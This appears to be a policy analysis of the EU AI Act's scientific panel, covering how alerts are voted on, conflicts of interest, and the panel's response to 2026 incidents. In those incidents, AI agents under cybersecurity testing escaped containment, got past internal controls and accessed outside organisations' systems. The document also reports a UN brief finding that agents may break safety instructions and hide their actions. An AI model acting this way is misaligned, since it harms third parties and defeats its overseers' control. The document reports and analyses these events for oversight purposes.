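The AI Office has good reasons not to give all 60 members its files. A full incident report may contain the exact inputs that got past a model's safeguards. If the report leaked, other attackers could use those inputs before the company fixed the problem, and perhaps against other companies' models too. Files are harder to protect when 60 people at different institutions have them than when a few officials use one secure system.

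Trade secrets are the other main concern. A model report may describe safety methods that took years to develop. Most panel members are academics who publish in the same field, and some may later work for a competitor. They can't forget what they have read, even if they keep their confidentiality promises.

Wider access might also make companies less frank. Wei and Heim point out that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because companies share less if they expect a penalty. A provider will report the incidents it must, but it may leave out near misses if it thinks they will end up in an alert.

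The panel can hardly warn about patterns across companies if it never sees more than one company's answers at a time. The European Commission has also had every member sign a declaration of confidentiality and can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The present rules are reasonably cautious about individual documents, but they give the panel no safe way to see patterns across companies.

The best compromise would be for the AI Office to give the whole panel a quarterly table of incidents. It could list the type of incident, the number at each provider and the date, with letters in place of company names and no technical details. Near misses would need their own column. This would be enough to spot the ten leaks in the example, and the AI Office could probably do it without changing the law. With so few large providers, members would sometimes guess which company was which, but they would learn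 little that a competitor could use.

A table without providers' names would not be enough for an alert, because an alert must give the provider's contact point. Members who saw a worrying pattern would still need a rapporteur, 20 supporters and the AI Office's consent to find out which companies it concerned and what had gone wrong. But they could use the table as evidence of why the request was necessary.

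## How far the panel's judgement can be relied on

The panel may send an alert about a model that turns out to be safe, or fail to send one about a model that is dangerous. The rules make the second error more likely, mainly because an alert needs so many votes and because members who start one receive no pay for it.

Silence is usually also the worse mistake. The AI Office evaluates every alert and can close a mistaken one, but nobody reviews the alerts that the panel never sends. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. Sending the alert is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

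p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the panel should send the alert whenever the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. The Act's low standard, "reason to suspect", fits this reasoning. But false alarms do more harm as they add up. The evaluation unit, where Stan counted 36 people, can't investigate a stream of weak alerts, and its staff might start to take the strong ones less seriously.

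### The majority and the missing voters

Article 18 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel" for an alert. This most naturally means a majority of all 60 members, not just those who vote, so 31 must agree, and missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. If 45 members take part, 31 is 69% of them. If 35 take part, it is 89%, and if 30 or fewer do, the panel can't send an alert.

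The draft regulation required a qualified majority of the panel for an alert. Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) objected to this because an alert does not automatically lead to a model's classification as a systemic risk. The Commission settled on a simple majority of all members. But if a quarter of the members don't vote, an alert still needs the support of more than two-thirds of those who do.

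The panel's rules of procedure could make a large difference. They must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a draft passes unless enough members object by a deadline. The regulation also requires the rules to be public, but none seem to be available yet. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, nor the notice about the panel's meeting later that month mentions any. Uuk reports that the other two advisory bodies have approved rules, with the Advisory Forum adopting its own on 16 November and the AI Board endorsing new ones two days later.

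Suppose that 45 members reply to a draft alert. Each of them has a 60% chance of supporting it if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it is not, and they decide independently. The result then depends heavily on how the panel treats the 15 who don't reply:

| Counting rule | Yes votes needed | Chance of an alert if the danger is real | Chance of an alert if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 60 members | 31 (69% of replies) | 14% | Under 0.01% |
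| Majority of the votes cast | 23 (51%) | 91% | 9% |
| Silence counts as a yes | 16 (36%) | Over 99.9% | 78% |

If all 60 replied, the first rule would work well, with a 93% chance of an alert about a real danger and a 4% chance of a false alarm. The problem therefore comes from combining the rule with low turnout.

Turnout also affects how much reassurance a failed vote provides. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a real danger before the vote. If all 60 members vote and the draft fails, the chance falls to under 1%. If only 45 vote and it fails, the chance is still about 9%. However, an alert that passes with 45 voters is very strong evidence of a real danger.

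Real votes are not independent, because members read the same draft and discuss it. If the evidence is clear enough that nine in ten voters support the alert, the alert will pass even if only 45 members vote. Low turnout matters most when the evidence is disputable, as it often will be for a risk that spans several providers.

The panel's make-up may lower turnout. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticises the national quotas and doubts that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus can each supply an expert on the most advanced models. Even without quotas, a panel that covers law, biology and computer security will include many members who know little about the subject of any given alert. Some will abstain because they don't feel qualified to judge, and the rule counts abstentions against the alert.

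A silence procedure, which counts members who don't reply as agreeing, would solve the turnout problem but create a legal one. Article 18 requires a "decision" by a majority, and recital 10 justifies this by the possible implications for the provider. A company could argue that 16 votes in favour and 15 members who didn't reply do not make a decision by 31 people. The rules of procedure may add "more specific procedures", but they can't lower the threshold.

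Getting more members to vote would be safer. Article 11 already requires them to respond to communications from the chair and the secretariat. The rules of procedure could allow electronic votes over, say, five working days and ask every member to vote yes, vote no or abstain with reasons.

### Voting on evidence that three people have read

When an alert relies on company records, 57 of the panel's 60 members have to trust the three who may read them. If each of the three judges the records correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If everyone else follows that majority, the panel is also right about 90% of the time, whether the alert gets 31 votes or 60. The AI Office therefore shouldn't treat such votes as dozens of separate opinions.

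Other members may refuse to support a claim they can't check. That is reasonable for a scientist, but it makes 31 votes harder to reach.

A good summary would help with both problems. It could include the number of incidents at each company, how the readers counted them, and the harmless explanations they considered. It should also include how confident each reader is, and any contributor could add a dissent. The AI Office could confirm that the figures match the records and that the summary contains no trade secrets, but it would then see an early draft of something it will later have to judge.

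If a summary's writers overlook something, such as a difference in how two companies define a leak, the summary will contain the same mistake and the rest of the panel can't find it. A security specialist among the panel's 57 members might recognise an attack from its exact wording, but the summary has to leave out that kind of detail.

The AI Office can correct a false alarm from the three readers by going back to the records, but if the readers miss something unusual, there will probably be no draft for anyone to check.

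### Ties to the companies

Article 10 of the regulation bars panel members from having contracts with providers only where these "could affect their independence". The European Commission's call for experts rules out any contractual relationship. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, so the regulation's version is more sensible.

The ban covers the member's own contracts but doesn't clearly cover those of the member's employer. This matters for people who work for organisations that test models, because their contract is with the organisation, even if a provider pays for some of its work. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

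The European Commission's proposed test for outside evaluators is broader because it also covers a provider's financial influence. An organisation could therefore fail that test while its staff still qualify for the panel.

Public declarations of interests are meant to bring such ties into the open. The form in the call asks about:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts in the past five years
- support in the past five years for the member's research or for the research entity they belong to
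- current shareholdings of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes
- patents and other intellectual property, expert testimony, and the interests of close family members

The five-year period is long enough to cover Miles Brundage's time at OpenAI, which ended in 2024. The form works less well for evaluation organisations. Members must name their employer, but the question about research support mentions grants, sponsorships and fellowships, and it is unclear whether this includes fees for testing a model. A final question covers anything else that might seem to undermine independence, but members have to judge what belongs there. The form also has no column for amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a company provides 2% of an organisation's income or 60%.

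The Commission publishes the declarations but takes technical measures to keep them out of search results, so searching for a member's name may not bring up that member's declaration.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission's staff find a conflict, they can reject the candidate, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafts or votes.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that this is not enough in a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It quotes a former American workplace safety official who said that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because no one can manage them. The ICCL points out that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and universities. It warns that providers will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel isn't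 objectively impartial, citing a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024.

An alert by itself imposes nothing on a provider, so the provider would probably have to challenge a later decision by the Commission. The provider could argue that biased advice led to that decision.

Zenner, by contrast, thinks the panel needs people who have tested advanced models themselves, and he accepts that many of the best have had research grants or testing contracts from industry. He thinks this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

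Zenner has the better argument about the panel as a whole. Excluding everyone with an indirect tie would remove many of the people most likely to recognise a dangerous result, and a few members with conflicts of interest can't decide a vote of 60. But his argument doesn't apply to the three people who read company records, because nobody else can correct their mistakes. The Commission should apply ICCL's strict standard to them. Article 7 already allows it to consider such conflicts when it appoints people to a task.

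Members can also be biased towards alarm. Mantas Mazeika, for example, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), which has publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The form asks about positions in which a member has "defended an opinion" in the field. Such views don't make anyone's evidence wrong, but a provider accused on thin evidence would be sure to mention them.

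Conflicts of interest make it harder to pass alerts about risks that span several providers. Suppose three companies each have ties to four different members of the 60-member panel. If an alert concerns one company, 56 members can vote. If it concerns all three, only 48 can, but the threshold is still 31 because members who can't vote still count towards the panel's total. If three-quarters of those 48 vote, the alert needs support from 31 out of 36, or 86%.

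Separate alerts would reduce these exclusions, because a member with ties to company A could vote on the alert about company B. However, that member might welcome an investigation into a competitor of company A.

### Pay, time and the AI Office's control

Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere. For example, the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members belong to a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member with little free time may have to choose between a paid report and an unpaid alert that may fail for lack of votes. The regulation also commits members to finishing assigned tasks on time, but an alert they start themselves has no deadline and is easy to put off. Reimbursement of travel expenses depends on what is left in the Commission's budget.

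One reason to limit pay is that if members could create paid work for themselves by starting alerts, companies would question their motives and the AI Office might receive many weak drafts. It would be better for the AI Office to request a standing task, such as looking for faults shared by several companies' models. A rapporteur who drafted an alert as part of that request could probably be paid under the existing rules, because Article 68(3) lists alerting the Office as one of the panel's tasks.

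The AI Office has considerable influence over the panel's work. It runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, and it decides on requests for company information and on alerts. The secretariat proposes the rules of procedure and must agree to them. The Commission, which both services are part of, selects the members, appoints rapporteurs and decides in 2028 whether to renew members' terms.

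The secretariat's most worrying power is identifying and managing conflicts of interest. If it can bar members from a vote, the AI Office can influence whether an alert it would receive passes. Excluding five supporters, for example, could reduce the votes for an alert from 33 to 28. There is no evidence that the AI Office has influenced a vote in this way, but the secretariat should publish the number of members excluded from each vote and the reasons.

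The AI Office may also have its own reasons to prefer that the panel not issue an alert. An alert can imply that the Office's staff overlooked something, and it adds to their workload. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. A panel member who hopes for a second term might hesitate to add to that criticism.

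The arrangement also has advantages. The AI Office has secure systems, lawyers and contacts at the companies, which would be expensive to duplicate for a part-time panel. It knows about ongoing investigations, so it can prevent a public hearing from warning a company too early. It also makes sense for an authority that is answerable in court, rather than 60 academics and researchers, to decide when to demand a company's secrets. The arrangement is not unusual, since the AI Office also provides the secretariat of the AI Board and attends its meetings without a vote, according to the Board's rules of procedure published by the European Commission (2024).

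The AI Office's influence is also limited. Article 7 allows members to start an alert "at any time", and nothing in the regulation lets the secretariat stop a vote or edit the text. The Act also forbids members to take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. The AI Office can make an alert difficult to prepare and can close it afterwards, but it can't lawfully stop 31 members who want to send one.

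The Commission could reduce the conflict without changing the law. The regulation makes two services jointly responsible for the secretariat but doesn't divide the work between them. The Joint Research Centre, which does not enforce the Act, could handle everything related to alerts, including conflicts of interest.

### Whether outsiders would learn of an alert

The publication duty in Article 12 does not mention alerts, so the public may never hear of one. The AI Office has to tell the AI Board about an alert only if it acts on the alert, and members must not disclose any confidential information.

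Outsiders can learn about an alert in a few ways. If the panel held a hearing, its conclusions are public. A journalist could also request the alert under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on access to documents, although the European Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests. The Commission's call for experts cites the same law to explain why the panel might keep a document secret, which suggests that documents should be open by default. However, people are unlikely to request an alert if they don't know it exists.

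The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts without details that identify the model or provider, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each. The adopted regulation includes neither measure. It does differ from the draft in important ways on transparency and conflicts of interest, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*.

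Publishing alerts would let other researchers check the panel's reasoning and let businesses that use the model protect themselves. The AI Office would also find it embarrassing to close a well-argued alert without explanation. Over several years, outsiders could compare alerts with what happened later and work out how often the panel was right.

Secrecy also has advantages. A published alert about an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. It could also damage a company over a mere suspicion, before the company had a chance to respond. If members knew that every alert would be widely reported, they might wait for proof, which would make silence even more likely. Removing names would not always help, since readers could often guess the company.

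Delayed publication would keep most of the benefits. The secretariat could publish each alert once the provider has fixed the problem, or after a year at the latest, with dangerous details removed. In the meantime, it could report every six months how many drafts the panel voted on, how many passed and how many the AI Office closed. Without those figures, an outsider who hears of no alerts can't tell whether the panel found nothing, failed to reach 31 votes, or sent a warning that the AI Office set aside.

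## The 2026 testing incidents and the panel's response

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents gave the panel its first chance to warn of a danger found at several companies. The panel met to discuss them and contributed questions for two of the companies, but as of 6 December no qualified alert is publicly known.

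### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI disclosed in July that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face. More than 700 agents got past OpenAI's internal controls and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents may have accessed.

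*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) dates the RubyGems incident to May. OpenAI did not formally report the incident, and a prompt report might have given the AI Office an early sign of the problem.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, in which its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Faisal names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner over whether the models were isolated from the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The incidents were public by 31 July, when senior Commission officials responded to both companies' disclosures by calling for developers to have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's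 *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)).

Google followed on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating its actions as within the test's scope.

### What the Commission and the panel did

In late August, the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security to more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese ones, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that this was the first use of the Commission's new enforcement powers. The requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

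The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission lists the meeting's subjects as incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI.

At the meeting, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, that many incidents might be going unreported, and that more capable models tended to stray further from their intended goals. This account comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

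On the day of the meeting, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. According to Euronews, both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

The panel's own questions probably went out later, because the European Commission says the panel has contributed to the requests "since" the special meeting. In the requests, the Commission asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. In late November, Uuk summarised a news report that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. The questions in that report closely match those in the Commission's notice, but also cover claims that new models are becoming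 harder to monitor. Since monitoring was on the panel's agenda in October, this suggests a second round of questions that drew on the panel's advice.

At its regular meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed its first work areas, and the AI Office invited members to propose topics for future work. Two of the areas, cyber risk and loss of control, cover the testing incidents. None is specifically about how different companies' models affect one another, although the Commission had recruited specialists in that subject. Members could propose it as a topic.

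It is not publicly known whether the Commission has asked Google about its incident. Google probably received one of the August requests, because Constantin reports Virkkunen as saying that they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. But the Commission has not named the recipients, and it sent those requests before Google disclosed the incident. By the special meeting, Google's incident had been public for three weeks, yet the Commission's notice about the later requests names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have provided enough information voluntarily, or the Commission may be questioning it without saying so.

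Contributing a question does not entitle panel members to read the answer. A rapporteur would have to formally request access, and the Commission's notice does not mention such a request.

An unpublished alert could exist, since the rules do not clearly require the secretariat to publish alerts. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a discussion of AI incidents on 18 November and a presentation by the panel's chair, but does not mention an alert. This is only weak evidence that no alert was issued, because the AI Office could have informed the Board in writing.

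The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

In their open letter, The Future Society and other groups ask EU leaders to make sure that such steps follow. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with every measure the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter's supporters, who include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

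### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are sufficient. She told Reuters that they cover a model's entire lifecycle and that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU also points to the threat of massive fines or even bans.

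Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market.

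An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny adds that the incident affected customers in the EU.

The text of the Act supports both sides. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. However, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before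 release were exempt.

Whether the Commission can examine a test probably depends on whether the model was already on the EU market. The exemption covers only activity before that point, so it does not protect a company that runs new tests on a model it already sells. If Claude Opus 4.7 was on sale in the EU when Anthropic tested it, the Commission has a strong case for examining that test. Its case is weaker for Anthropic's unreleased model. If a company later releases such a model, the AI Office can ask whether its risk assessment took the escape into account, but if the company abandons the model, there may be little to enforce.

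Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a related problem with withdrawing a model from the market. He told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the fault or switched to another model, but that this does not prevent the next incident. He suggests checking whether companies have kept their Code of Practice commitments, and possibly restricting models' internet access until the companies have solved the safety problems. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but does not have enough political backing, resources or expertise.

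This dispute matters for alerts because Article 90 covers only general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition leaves out models used for research before release. An alert would therefore be less open to challenge if the panel based it on a released model and used the testing incident as evidence of how that model behaves.

### The United Nations panel's brief

The United Nations has its own panel of 40 independent AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which cannot investigate companies. It published a brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, within twelve weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), says that three conditions for losing control of AI were present at once: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

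According to the brief, the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not present that uncertainty as reassuring.

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU panel, so a lack of experts who understood the incident is unlikely to explain the difference in speed. The UN panel could publish its brief without access to confidential files or 31 votes for a formal warning. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the UN does not have to approve the panel's findings.

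The EU panel could do something similar in a published opinion. In September, it could have published one on what the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had in common. The UN brief focuses on one company's incident, although Bengio said in the press release that such misaligned goals had also appeared elsewhere.

The brief is a limited model for the EU panel. No regulator has to respond to it, and the UN panel's mandate excludes policy prescriptions. The brief shows how quickly experts can explain an incident in public, but only the EU panel can send a warning that starts a two-week deadline for an authority with the power to fine.

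### A shared fault, or something more?

None of the incidents appears to have depended on another company's model. OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face if Anthropic and Google had never built their models. On the public evidence, the incidents reflect a shared fault, not an ecosystem risk. The number of OpenAI's agents does not change this, because they all came from one provider.

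The fault is less clear, because the companies may have made different mistakes with similar results. OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to contain them, Anthropic and its partner misunderstood whether the models were isolated, and Google's model seems to have misjudged the limits of its test. In each case, though, a model kept acting against a real organisation. This behaviour matters more to the public than a badly isolated test environment, because a released model may behave the same way for its users.

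The published figures do not show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to about one in 47,000, but with so few incidents, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The total number of runs may also be the wrong denominator, because a model that cannot reach the internet cannot attack anyone there. If the models had internet access in only 300 of the runs, for example, the rate among those runs would be one in 100.

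Comparing the companies is even harder because they reported different things. Anthropic found three incidents, Google described one test in which a model reached three companies, and OpenAI counted agents. Anthropic's three incidents are therefore not comparable to the three companies in Google's test.

The cases could also share a common dependence. If several companies used the same testing firm or the same software to isolate their models, one mistake there could expose all of them at once. Similar training could also explain similar behaviour, for example if companies reward models for completing hacking exercises but rarely penalise them for exceeding the agreed limits. The companies' disclosures, as reported, do not establish either connection.

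Competition may also have contributed. Gori told Soares that companies are still under strong pressure to move quickly, which could explain why they neglect isolation.

### One alert or three

The panel could have sent one alert or three. Each company's model may pose a risk by itself, so three alerts would fit even the narrow reading of Article 90. One alert naming all three models would also be defensible.

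Three separate alerts would have been better than a joint one, mainly because the evidence is uneven across the providers. A gap in the facts about Google could delay a decision about OpenAI if both are in the same alert. The panel could have used the same description of the shared behaviour in all three alerts and sent each one as soon as it was ready.

| Provider | Strongest public evidence | Main gap |
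|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A break-in at Hugging Face that affected customers in the EU | Whether the models involved, or close relatives, were on the EU market |
| Anthropic | Three incidents, found in a systematic review of its tests | How often its released models would exceed the limits of a test if they could |
| Google | Access to three companies' systems in one test | Which version of Gemini was involved, and whether released versions behave in the same way |

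The test in Article 90 is whether a model poses a risk at Union level, so an alert would not have needed proof that a company in the EU had already suffered damage. The panel could have argued that the same model might next break into a European hospital or bank, but it would have had to explain why this was a concrete possibility. The link to advanced capabilities should be relatively easy to make, because a model with poor hacking skills would do much less damage if it escaped.

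Panel members could have collected some of the missing evidence themselves. They could have built a closed network of fictional companies, told each released model which companies it was allowed to test, and counted how often it attacked the others. If, in 500 trials each, one provider's model had exceeded the limits 40 times, another's 35 times and a third's twice, the results would have supported alerts about the first two models and suggested that the third provider had found a way to reduce the problem. The test could not have shown how unreleased models behave, and some providers might have restricted access to the relevant hacking abilities.

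Other evidence would have to come from the companies. The panel would need to know which model version was involved, what instructions and access it had, when staff noticed the problem, and whether the model still exceeded its limits after the company's fix. To find out whether the tests shared a dependence, the panel would also need to know who designed and hosted each one.

### What the questions achieved

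The questions were more practical than an alert because members did not need 31 votes or enough evidence to make a claim against a particular model. They could ask about what they did not know, and the Commission could put their questions to two companies at once.

Asking about "all instances" in which models had breached containment may prove especially useful. The question also covers escapes that caused little or no harm, so the Commission could learn of near misses, and perhaps of other cases like RubyGems. An alert based on the known incidents would not by itself have revealed the unknown ones, although the AI Office could have responded by asking the same questions.

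An alert would have given the panel more control. When the panel contributes questions, the AI Office decides which ones to use, which companies receive them and what happens to the answers. In an alert, the panel chooses the models and states its own conclusion, and some of its members then advise on any measure that follows.

An alert in October would probably have changed little at first for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the AI Office had already decided to request information from them. It might have made more difference for Google, because there is no public sign that the Commission has sent Google the same questions.

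The trends the experts described on 9 October are harder to put in an alert. Their concern about weak security practices applied to leading companies in general, not to a particular model, and their concern about unreported incidents was partly about what nobody outside the companies knew. The panel told Virkkunen about both in person, but she had no deadline for responding, and the public learned of the warning through the press.
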